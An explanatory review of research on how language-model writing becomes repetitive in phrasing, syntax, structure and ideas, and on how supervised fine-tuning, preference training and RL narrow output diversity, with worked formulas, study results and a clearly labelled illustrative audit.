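"A quiet meditation on the human cost" and "a bold portrait of the modern city" share only two words, but their parts of speech follow the same sequence: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) calls such a sequence a syntactic template when it recurs often in a body of text. The paper's software labels every word with its part of speech, finds the 100 most frequent sequences of labels and counts the texts that contain at least one.

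A range of models summarised film reviews, news articles and medical evidence. On average, 95 per cent of the models' film summaries contained a template six words long, against 38 per cent of the human ones. For news, the figures were 89.6 and 36 per cent. The gap was only five percentage points for medical reviews, at 88.3 and 83.3 per cent, because people write those to a formula too.

Length explains some of this. GPT-4o's film summaries had about as many templates per word as the human ones (0.041 against 0.040), while Llama 3 70B's had 0.151. In news, every model's rate was between 1.8 and 3.2 times the human rate. Raising the temperature of the open model OLMo 7B from 0.8 to 0.95, which makes its word choices more random, left the share of film summaries with a template at about 97 per cent.

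A developer can also search for a particular sentence structure, such as "It's not a kitchen, it's a memory". Paech and colleagues wrote search patterns that match this structure regardless of the specific words used, and found it up to 6.3 times as often in models' text as in human writing.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave models 500 words of a human text, had them write the next 500 and compared the results on 66 linguistic features. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("The board rejected the plan, citing its cost") two to five times as often as people. They used nominalisations, such as "the rejection of the plan", 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier given only the 66 features identified the right source, a person or one of six models, 66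 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing among seven equally common sources.

Models impose a similar style on text that people have written. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that even minimal edits by models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent. When people revised essays themselves, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5 per cent.

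### Repeated document structure

Fifty essays on tariffs, beekeeping and remote work might all begin by remarking that the world is changing fast, continue with three headed sections of equal length and end by restating all three, even if their wording differs. A simple way to measure this repetition is to record each essay's type of opening, number of sections and type of ending, then calculate the share of essays with the most common combination.

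Structural habits are counted directly less often than words, but Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) measured one in fiction in *Echoes in AI*. They cut stories into segments of 30 or 50 words and gave a segment a higher score the less often its plot recurred when a model continued the same story again. They then looked for places where a high score immediately fell by more than half, which suggests that the writer introduced a surprise and dropped it. Their measure of these falls was 7.8 to 11.3 per cent for stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3, and 0.4 to 3.7 per cent for human stories. The models' stories with steep falls tended to rush to an ending and leave the mystery unexplained.

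### Repeated plots and ideas

Stories can repeat a plot element without sharing a phrase. For example, the keeper might find a letter from his dead wife in thirty of fifty stories about a lighthouse. Xu and colleagues give a real example, using a very short story by Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give up and turns his back. They had GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from the man's question. In 50 versions the policeman told him to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and in 16 there was a bakery on the way.

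To measure such echoes, they stopped each story after every segment and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from that point. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained the plot of a given later segment. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations, written from the first $j$ segments, that contain the plot of segment $i$, the segment's score is

$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}, \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

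The weights $\lambda^j$ make an echo count for more when the model had seen less of the story. If, at every stage, one continuation in 20 repeats the plot, the score is 3.00. A segment that no continuation repeats scores 13.82, which is the value for a probability of one in a million. The program evidently replaces zero with a tiny number. The score therefore depends mainly on whether any echo occurs.

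The test covered 100 human stories, half from Reddit and half plot summaries of television episodes, and models' stories from the same prompts. Human stories scored significantly higher, by more than six points in the comparison with Llama 3. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for judging Llama's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 and 1.6 points on the two sets, so the two models share many of their plots. The higher human scores show that models seldom reinvent what people write. But Xu and colleagues compared the human stories only with models' continuations, so they did not measure how often people given the same prompt would repeat one another.

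In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and reported results for 25 models in detail. They compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. For example, two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly described it as a river, and less often as a weaver.

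In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. "River" occurred in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers and "weaver" in 13.6 per cent. In 2,150 of the original answers, the shares were 90.2 and 3.3 per cent. One idea therefore dominated, with many rare alternatives and hardly any second group.

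They summarise such shares as an effective number of ideas, where $s_k$ is the share of idea $k$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k s_k \ln s_k\right)$$

On this measure of variety, three equally common ideas score 3. The newer models' metaphors scored 6.2, but 132 of the answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of those answers came from five models. The answers that gave only one metaphor scored 1.9, so the habit of listing options had made the ideas look more varied than they were.

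Schaeffer and colleagues also found that pairs of answers with different ideas exceeded the 0.8 threshold 20 to 32 per cent of the time, simply because they responded to the same prompt. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded it two to three times as often, so the convergence is real but smaller than the original comparison with unrelated prompts suggested. It is also unknown how far people would converge on the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

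### An audit, worked through with invented figures

A developer can combine these measures as follows.

1. Choose about 40 prompts typical of the model's intended work, and collect human texts of the same genre and similar length.
2. Sample 50 answers to each prompt at temperature 1. Sample a second set at the settings that users will get, to see what cautious sampling adds.
3. Record each answer's opening, number of sections and ending.
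4. Count phrases and syntactic templates per million words, and divide by the human rates. Compare one part of the human corpus with another in the same way, to see how much people's writing varies. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales its results by the differences between consecutive passages of human text for this reason.
5. Sort the answers to each prompt by main idea, and calculate the effective number.
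6. Run the same counts on the training examples, the base model and, if possible, a copy of the model saved after each stage of training. A base model does not reliably answer requests, so give both models the start of a human text to continue, as Reinhart and colleagues did.

The figures below are invented for illustration. They describe an imaginary model trained by SFT on synthetic essays and then on preferences. Its 2,000 answers average 600 words, or 1.2 million words in all.

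| Habit | Human texts | Base model | Training examples | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A testament to", per million words | 5 | 8 | 360 | 400 |
| Ends with a summary | 20% | 15% | 45% | 82% |
| Opens with a question | 8% | 7% | 6% | 30% |
| One six-word template, per 1,000 words | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The final model uses "a testament to" about 80 times as often as human writers do. The examples are the likely source, because they contain the phrase almost as often as the final model's answers do, while the base model hardly uses it. If the human corpus has two million words, the phrase appears in it only ten times, and with so small a count the true ratio could be anywhere from about 40 to 170.

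The SFT examples explain only part of the closing summaries. A student model that matched them would end 45 per cent of its answers with a summary, so something after SFT probably added the rest. Preference training could have done this, or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request). Question openings are no more common in the examples than in human writing, so the examples are probably not their source. The base model already used the template almost as often as the final model does, so the template dates from pretraining.

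Ideas need to be counted separately for each prompt. If 35 of 50 essays on city planning argue for denser housing, 10 for better transport and 5 for more parks, the effective number of ideas is 2.2. With 50 answers, a share near one half has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a small difference on one prompt could easily be due to chance.

Matching rates are only circumstantial evidence. The developer could test the first explanation by removing "a testament to" from the examples, retraining from the same base model and again counting how often the phrase appears.

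### What the published comparisons can attribute

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) lists human feedback and sampling settings among the possible causes of overused words, and concludes that working out how much each cause contributes "is not straightforward". For instance, if raters prefer answers containing "delve", training on their ratings will make the word more common even if no example contained it. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examines this possible influence of human feedback.

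*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), the published version of Reinhart and colleagues' study, reports that instruction-tuned models differ more from human writers than base models do. This is good evidence that post-training adds to the artificial style. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of synthetic examples, because instruction-tuned models have usually gone through both SFT and preference training.

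Most of the templates in OLMo's output evidently predate fine-tuning. OLMo's developers published its training data, so Shaib and colleagues could search a ten-billion-token sample of the pretraining data. About 75 per cent of the templates were among the common sequences in that sample, compared with 34 per cent of other sequences from OLMo's output. Fine-tuning could still have made the templates more frequent. Testing this would require comparing how often they appear in responses to the same prompts before and after fine-tuning.

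The same study included Alpaca, which learned from synthetic examples without preference training. Its two versions used templates in 92.4 and 89.2 per cent of film summaries. The Llama 2 chat models, which had preference training, used them slightly more often, in 93.0 to 99.3 per cent of summaries. This is weak evidence against synthetic examples being the main cause of template use, but the Alpaca and Llama 2 chat models also had different base models and wrote answers of different lengths.

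The prompt also affects how formulaic the output is. OLMo produced templates in 99.1 per cent of texts when asked for material such as textbook passages and blog posts, and in 82.6 per cent when continuing ordinary web text. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or to write as a startling poet, among other rewordings. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that the judge could classify, but did not significantly increase the effective number of ideas. The chat template, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation, may also reduce variety. Paech and colleagues cite research in which this formatting alone had that effect, so an audit should include a run without it.

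The other studies provide little evidence about causes. Paech and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did not test base models, and Jiang and colleagues mention contamination from synthetic data only as one possible explanation for the similarity between models. A direct test would be to train one copy of a base model on human answers and another on synthetic answers to the same requests, then run the audit on both. Schaffelder and Gatt's comparison came close, but they started from models that could already follow instructions and did not count phrases, templates or document structures.

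### Why judges miss these habits, and how far readers agree

Developers often have a language model grade answers one at a time, so the grader cannot detect that a word such as "flickered" appears in every one of 2,000 stories. Paech and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to avoid about 2,000 of its overused patterns, which removed 92 per cent of the occurrences. When GPT-5 graded single pieces for coherence, repetition and overall quality, the model's score rose only from 67.8 to 68.9 out of 100. Either the patterns hardly affect the quality of a single piece, or GPT-5 barely detected them. In both cases, training a model to raise that score would barely discourage the patterns.

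*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with professional editors at identifying "slop", a popular term for generic, low-quality text of the kind associated with AI. The researchers asked 19 experts to define the term and turned the answers into a guide covering faults such as irrelevance, padding, repetition and unsuitable tone. Three copy-editors used the guide on news articles and short answers to search queries, some of them written by people, and labelled about a third of the texts slop. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, given the same guide, labelled between 3 and 8 per cent slop, and their agreement with the editors was no better than chance.

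However, the editors hardly agreed with one another on that label either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. A second statistic, which suits unevenly distributed labels better, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. The models' poor scores therefore partly reflect the editors' inconsistent labelling.

The editors agreed more closely on which passages were bad. Between 64 and 80 per cent of the text that one editor marked overlapped with another's marks, though one editor marked more than three times as many passages per article as another, which makes overlap more likely. On the second statistic, they agreed well about whether a text contained factual errors (0.75) but poorly about structure (0.15), which covers repetition and templated writing. Agreement on structure was higher for news articles alone (0.51),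 which may mean that readers recognise a formula more easily in a genre they know.

Some judges also reward these habits. Shaib and colleagues cite research showing that reward models give too much weight to length, structure and jargon. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that models' scores correlated less with the average human rating where people disagreed or where the answers were of similar quality. The weaker correlation for answers of similar quality is partly statistical, because any correlation weakens when the scores lie close together. Still, if a reward model scores equally good answers differently because of a stylistic habit, training will push the language model towards the habit it favours.

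An automatic judge is more reliable when asked a narrower question. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 only whether one plot appeared in another text, its verdicts on 20 pairs correlated at 0.85 with the average of four people's verdicts. The correlation was 0.50 for similarity of numerical representations and 0.33 for Self-BLEU, which counts shared word sequences.

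## At which stage of training a model's answers become alike

Finding out which stage of training produced a model's habits requires sampling answers from copies of the model saved after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* with Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the intermediate copies. Earlier studies had attributed the loss of variety to DPO in stories, to the reward step in creative tasks, and to SFT in reasoning. According to Karouzos and colleagues, none of those studies had separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data.

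### Olmo 3 after each stage

The study covered 13 copies, or checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters and all descended from one base model. They belong to three lines of training:

- The Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then RL with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
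- The Instruct models answer directly. They learned from about 2.2 million examples drawn from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, then from about 260,000 preference pairs, and then from the same kind of RL.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. Their developers applied RL straight to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

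Karouzos and colleagues tested every checkpoint on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, removed any reasoning and compared the final answers.

Their main measure starts with a small model that turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of answer $i$, scaled to length 1. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. For $K$ answers to one prompt, the embedding distance is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

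$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The Vendi Score turns the same similarities into a number of distinct answers. A program puts the cosines in a table with $K$ rows and $K$ columns, divides every entry by $K$ and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These are $K$ numbers that sum to one, and they take the place of the shares in the effective number of ideas:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

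Suppose two answers have a similarity of 0.9. The eigenvalues are $(1+0.9)/2 = 0.95$ and $(1-0.9)/2 = 0.05$, and the score is $\exp(0.199)$, so the pair counts as about 1.22 distinct answers. At a similarity of 0.5 the pair would count as 1.75, and at zero as 2. However, the score isn't a count of themes, because sixteen stories with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair would score about 2.7 even though they form no groups.

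The table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance each stage removed or restored, as a percentage averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The Instruct line's loss came in two large steps, and both lines ended with a little over a third of the base model's variety. Over the same stages, the average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 distinct answers in 16.

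The Think line's stories became more alike in meaning even as their wording became more varied. The embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A measure of wording alone would therefore have suggested that the stories had become more varied. Another measure, which uses a classifier to check whether answers contradict each other, hardly changed (1.16 before post-training and 1.12 after). Evidently, stories with similar overall meaning could still disagree on details.

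The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Here are the embedding distances for four of the more open-ended ones.

| Task | Base | Think after SFT | Think, final | Instruct after SFT | Instruct, final | RL-Zero, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.202 | 0.523–0.546 |
| Contested topics | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.090 | 0.367–0.400 |
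| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.282 | 0.081 | 0.404–0.436 |
| Alpaca requests | 0.319 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.170 | 0.113 | 0.155–0.319 |

### How far the stage table can be trusted

The Instruct line's figure of −38 for SFT is measured against the base model, but this SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had already been through SFT. That checkpoint had only 38 per cent of the base model's variety left, and further SFT on broader data raised this to 62 per cent.

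Summaries regained a good deal of variety, but the distance for stories rose only from 0.240 to 0.276. On WildBench, a set of demanding requests from real users, it fell further, from 0.160 to 0.129. The cause of these changes is uncertain because the new data both added sources and left out the reasoning traces, and Karouzos and colleagues point out that retraining a narrowed model may have its own effects. They recommend using more teachers, and some of the evidence on multi-teacher data supports this. Still, the two lines ended at almost the same level, which suggests that the data influenced when the variety disappeared more than how much was left. Because no line learned from human-written answers alone, the study can't show whether synthetic answers narrow a model more than human ones do.

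Some of the loss is welcome, because a model that gets a sum right eight times in 16 and wrong in eight different ways has more varied answers than one that is right every time. For six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers therefore also measured the distance among correct answers alone. On GSM8K, the Think line's distance fell from 0.172 to 0.051 over all answers and from 0.135 to 0.050 over the correct ones, a fall about 70 per cent as large.

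The paper's estimates of the remaining share range from less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, a programming test, to 83 per cent on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey constraints. These estimates seem to depend on the method of calculation. For MBPP, another programming test, the text gives 38 per cent, but calculating the share from the tabulated distances for the final Think model gives 65 per cent.

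When a model's answers are alike, sampling several and choosing the most frequent helps less, even in mathematics. Choosing the most frequent of 16 answers to each GSM8K problem raises the base model's accuracy from 56.0 to 80.4 per cent. It raises the Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, partly because that model starts at 93 per cent and partly because its 16 solutions are nearly the same.

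Stories can't be filtered for correctness, but GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, rated the final Think and Instruct models' stories better than the base model's in 97 per cent of comparisons. Some of the lost variety may therefore have been incoherent or unfinished writing that few readers would miss, but the study doesn't report how much.

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the variety, but they also changed less. They solved between 49.8 and 61.0 per cent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56.0 for the base model. Their stories were as varied as the base model's, but the judge preferred them only 49 to 55 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because the models were never rewarded for writing. These results only weakly support the idea that RL improves prose without narrowing it, since the prose did not improve here.

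The Alpaca requests, which call for open-ended answers, are more informative. The RL-Zero model with general rewards beat the base model on 77 per cent of them, the best result of the six, but its embedding distance, a measure of variety, fell by about half, from 0.319 to 0.155. The models with rewards for code and for instruction following lost nearly as much variety on this task and gained little or nothing in quality, so better answers don't fully explain the loss.

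Sampling at 0.6 probably exaggerates the narrowing somewhat. When the researchers lowered the base model's temperature from 1 to 0.6, its distance fell by 11 per cent, which is small next to 62 per cent. A narrowed model might lose more or less than that 11 per cent.

They also tested whether reasoning before answering was the cause, by giving the Think models an empty reasoning block so that they answered at once. In stories, the distance rose only from 0.199 to 0.245. The paper concludes that this did not restore variety on any of the tasks, but in its own table the distance for summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323. However, the share of those summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38 to 12.5 per cent, so bad summaries may account for much of the new variety.

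### Why copying examples narrows a model

In theory, a student that minimises the SFT loss would reproduce the teacher's full range of answers if the dataset had many answers to every prompt, but a real dataset usually has one. A few words into an example, hardly any other example begins the same way, so the data contain only one next token at that point.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work through how supervised fine-tuning changes a single prediction. Suppose the model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training example contains the third. One training step changes the tokens' scores, from which the model computes the probabilities, in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The score of every alternative falls, however sensible the alternative is. If the example reads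 "I like coffee", "tea" becomes less likely along with the nonsense. Further training on the example would continue this until "coffee" had a probability of 1. Developers stop long before that, and a model carries over what it learns between similar contexts, so in practice the narrowing is partial.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) traces the loss of variety to two processes. First, the model fits the common patterns in a small dataset and ignores the rare ones. If 95 of 100 example stories open with the weather and five with dialogue, a short training run may teach the model to open only with the weather. Second, the model forgets continuations that it knew from pretraining but that the dataset happens not to contain.

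In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca's synthetic answers, then sampled ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made all six models' answers to short everyday requests more repetitive. For Mistral 12B, Self-BLEU, which measures overlap among answers, rose from 12.7 to 44.5. This model had only been pretrained before the experiment, which involved no preference training or RL, so SFT on synthetic answers is enough by itself to make a model's answers more alike.

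### Losses that leave room for other answers

Li and colleagues propose a replacement for the SFT loss called GEM, for Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization. A simplified version shows the idea. Training takes probability only from the model's current favourite, and it stops as soon as the example's token becomes the most likely one. In Klypa and Cherednichenko's notation, the full loss for one token is

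$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p] + \mathbb{E}_{p^{\beta}}[\log p], \qquad p^{\beta} \propto p^{1/\beta}, \quad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $q$ is the distribution in the data, $p$ is the model's distribution, and $p^{\beta}$ is a sharpened copy of $p$ that the training step treats as fixed. The first term is ordinary SFT. The second lowers the probability of tokens that are already very likely under the model.

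Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy on the sharpened copy, up to a constant factor. Training therefore fits the sharpened copy to the data and leaves the model itself flatter. If the example's token already has probability 0.9 and a single alternative has 0.1, ordinary SFT raises the token's score in proportion to $1 - 0.9 = 0.10$. With GEM at $\beta = 0.8$, the sharpened probability is 0.94, so the increase is proportional to only 0.06.

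GEM is meant to limit forgetting. For rare patterns, they turn to focal loss, a method from computer vision that gives less weight to whatever a model already predicts well. Their own loss, TOFU (Tempered Focal), combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TOFU}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[g(\hat p, \gamma)\,\beta \log p^{\beta}\right], \qquad g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma p (1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

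The weight $g$ depends on $\hat p$, the probability that the model gives the example's token. With $\gamma = 3$, the value used in the paper, $g$ is about 0.004 when $\hat p = 0.9$ and 1.29 when $\hat p = 0.1$. The surprising token therefore counts more than 300 times as much as the predictable one.

The results for Mistral 12B are typical. A lower Self-BLEU score means less repetition. A Llama model rated quality from 0 to 5.

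| | Base | Ordinary SFT | Focal loss | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings, Self-BLEU | 11.4 | 22.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| Story endings, quality | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Short requests, Self-BLEU | 12.7 | 44.5 | 29.3 | 27.7 | 21.2 |
| Short requests, quality | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

TOFU brought story endings almost back to the base model's level of repetition and kept most of the gain in quality. Answers were limited to 64 tokens, but the pattern also held in runs that allowed up to 512. Another loss function, λ-PR, cut Self-BLEU on story endings to 3.7, but quality fell to 2.5, so repetition scores need to be read alongside quality scores.

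If training ran to the optimum, a GEM model would be identical to an ordinary SFT model sampled at a temperature of $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.8$, that temperature is 1.25, and an opening that appears in 90 per cent of the examples would appear in 85 per cent of either model's answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko acknowledge the equivalence but reply that real training stops short of the optimum, so the models end up different. That may be right, but the comparison in the table used a temperature of 1 for every model, so it doesn't show how much of GEM's effect a user could get by raising an ordinary model's temperature.

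The experiments also don't separate the two proposed causes very well. GEM and focal loss each reduced repetition, but any loss function that makes a model's predictions less confident might do the same. Ordinary SFT, focal loss, GEM and TOFU all scored about the same on ARC and MMLU, two tests of factual knowledge, and only λ-PR did consistently worse. Any knowledge the models lost in ordinary SFT was therefore not mainly factual knowledge of the kind these tests measure.

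In mathematics, the extra variety helped a model find at least one right answer. On MinervaMath, a set of science problems, DeepSeek-Math 7B solved 34.2 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts after ordinary SFT, and 39.3 per cent after TOFU. Its average accuracy per attempt was no better, at 12.5 per cent after ordinary SFT and 12.0 per cent after TOFU. The answers were sampled at temperature 1 for ordinary SFT and 0.3 for TOFU, so the training loss may not be the only reason for the gap.

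Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, object that GEM encourages variety at every token, including those where only one choice is right. After "5 × 3 =" a model has no use for alternatives. Their loss adds a penalty only at positions where the model sees several plausible continuations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SED-SFT}} = \sum_t \left[-\log p_t + \lambda M_t \left(p_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

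Here $p_t$ is the probability of the example's token, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, is the weight of the penalty. $M_t$ is 1 if the combined probability of the model's two or three most likely tokens is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In the best setting, the threshold selected the 30 per cent of positions where the model was least certain. The penalty is smallest when $p_t$ is one half, but the loss still raises $p_t$ above that. At $p_t = 0.9$, the upward gradient is 28 per cent of its usual size.

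Chen and colleagues wanted the model's answers to be varied before RL, because RL can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 examples with each loss, continued training with GRPO and averaged the scores on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT loss | Self-BLEU after SFT | Score after SFT | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.12 | 22.25 | 35.65 |
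| GEM | 38.53 | 20.58 | 32.66 |
| DFT | 51.26 | 25.43 | 30.95 |
| SED-SFT | 35.57 | 22.04 | 37.71 |

DFT, which weights tokens by the model's confidence in them, produced the best model after SFT and the worst after RL, and its answers were the most repetitive, which fits the argument. GEM fits it less well, because its answers were more varied than ordinary SFT's but its final score was still lower. SED-SFT's two-point lead also depends on how many positions are penalised. When the researchers applied the penalty to 50 or 20 per cent of positions instead of 30, the final score was 35.73 or 35.68, not meaningfully better than ordinary SFT's. Nobody has yet shown that SED-SFT helps with prose.

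### Why rewards can narrow a model too

RL gives the model no example to copy, but it starts from a model that already prefers some answers to others. The mathematics of the KL penalty shows what happens to those preferences. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is once more the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of RL. The best solution, as given earlier, is

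$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. If we put this in place of the reward in $J$, the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

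The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose that after SFT a model opens its stories with the weather nine times as often as with dialogue, and that both openings earn the same reward. The exponential is then 1, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1 whatever the strength of the penalty. For the two to become equally common, the reward for dialogue would have to be higher by $\beta \ln 9$, or about 0.09 at the $\beta$ of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. If the reward for the weather were higher by 0.05 instead, the ratio would rise to 31 to 1. Reward models for writing do have such preferences, sometimes for a single theme.

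Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this result by treating the starting model as a prior belief about which answers are good and the reward as evidence. The optimum combines the two, so answers that earn equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. The paper also notes that maximising the reward alone must turn the model into a degenerate distribution.

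The penalty gives only a very weak guarantee against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty does prevent collapse, because every answer that was possible at the start keeps a probability above zero. But in the earlier example with a $\beta$ of 0.03, the weaker answer kept a probability of only about 0.005 per cent, so a user would almost never see it.

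*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is designed to collapse onto one mode, or cluster of probable answers. Researchers have often blamed this collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers and has a reputation for settling on one mode. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers and is supposed to cover all the modes.

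In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues show that this rule of thumb doesn't carry over reliably to RL, where the direction of the KL divergence changes the target distribution itself. Under forward KL, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(c - r(y))$, where $c$ is a constant larger than every reward, so equal rewards also preserve the 9-to-1 ratio. They report that both directions tend to produce concentrated targets under common settings, such as a weak penalty and verifiable rewards that are equal for all correct answers. Better optimisation would only bring the model closer to the concentrated target. Their method, MARA, changes the target so that it has several modes.

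The observation is older than this explanation. The usual reference is Kirk and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, it found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts.

Without a penalty, an imbalance between equally good answers can grow. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an idealised model that picks one of several outcomes and improves by infinitely small steps. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

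$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The probability multiplies the advantage, so the more common of two equally good answers receives the larger push. For example, a model might give one correct solution 63 per cent of the time, another 7 per cent of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7 and both solutions have an advantage of 0.3. The right-hand side is $0.3 \times (0.63 - 0.07) = 0.168$, which is positive, so the gap widens. Under the equation, the ratio between the two solutions grows from 9 to 1 to roughly 50 to 1 by the time wrong answers fall to 1 per cent. The growth slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink.

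Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, but results from Olmo 3 suggest that an ordinary training run may end well before it happens. Neither the Think nor the Instruct line had a KL penalty in its RL stage, yet during that stage the Think models regained four points of variety on average and the Instruct models lost five. The Instruct line's result on GSM8K does look like what the theory predicts. The reward there was for correct answers, and during RL the Instruct line lost variety equal to 37 per cent of the base model's.

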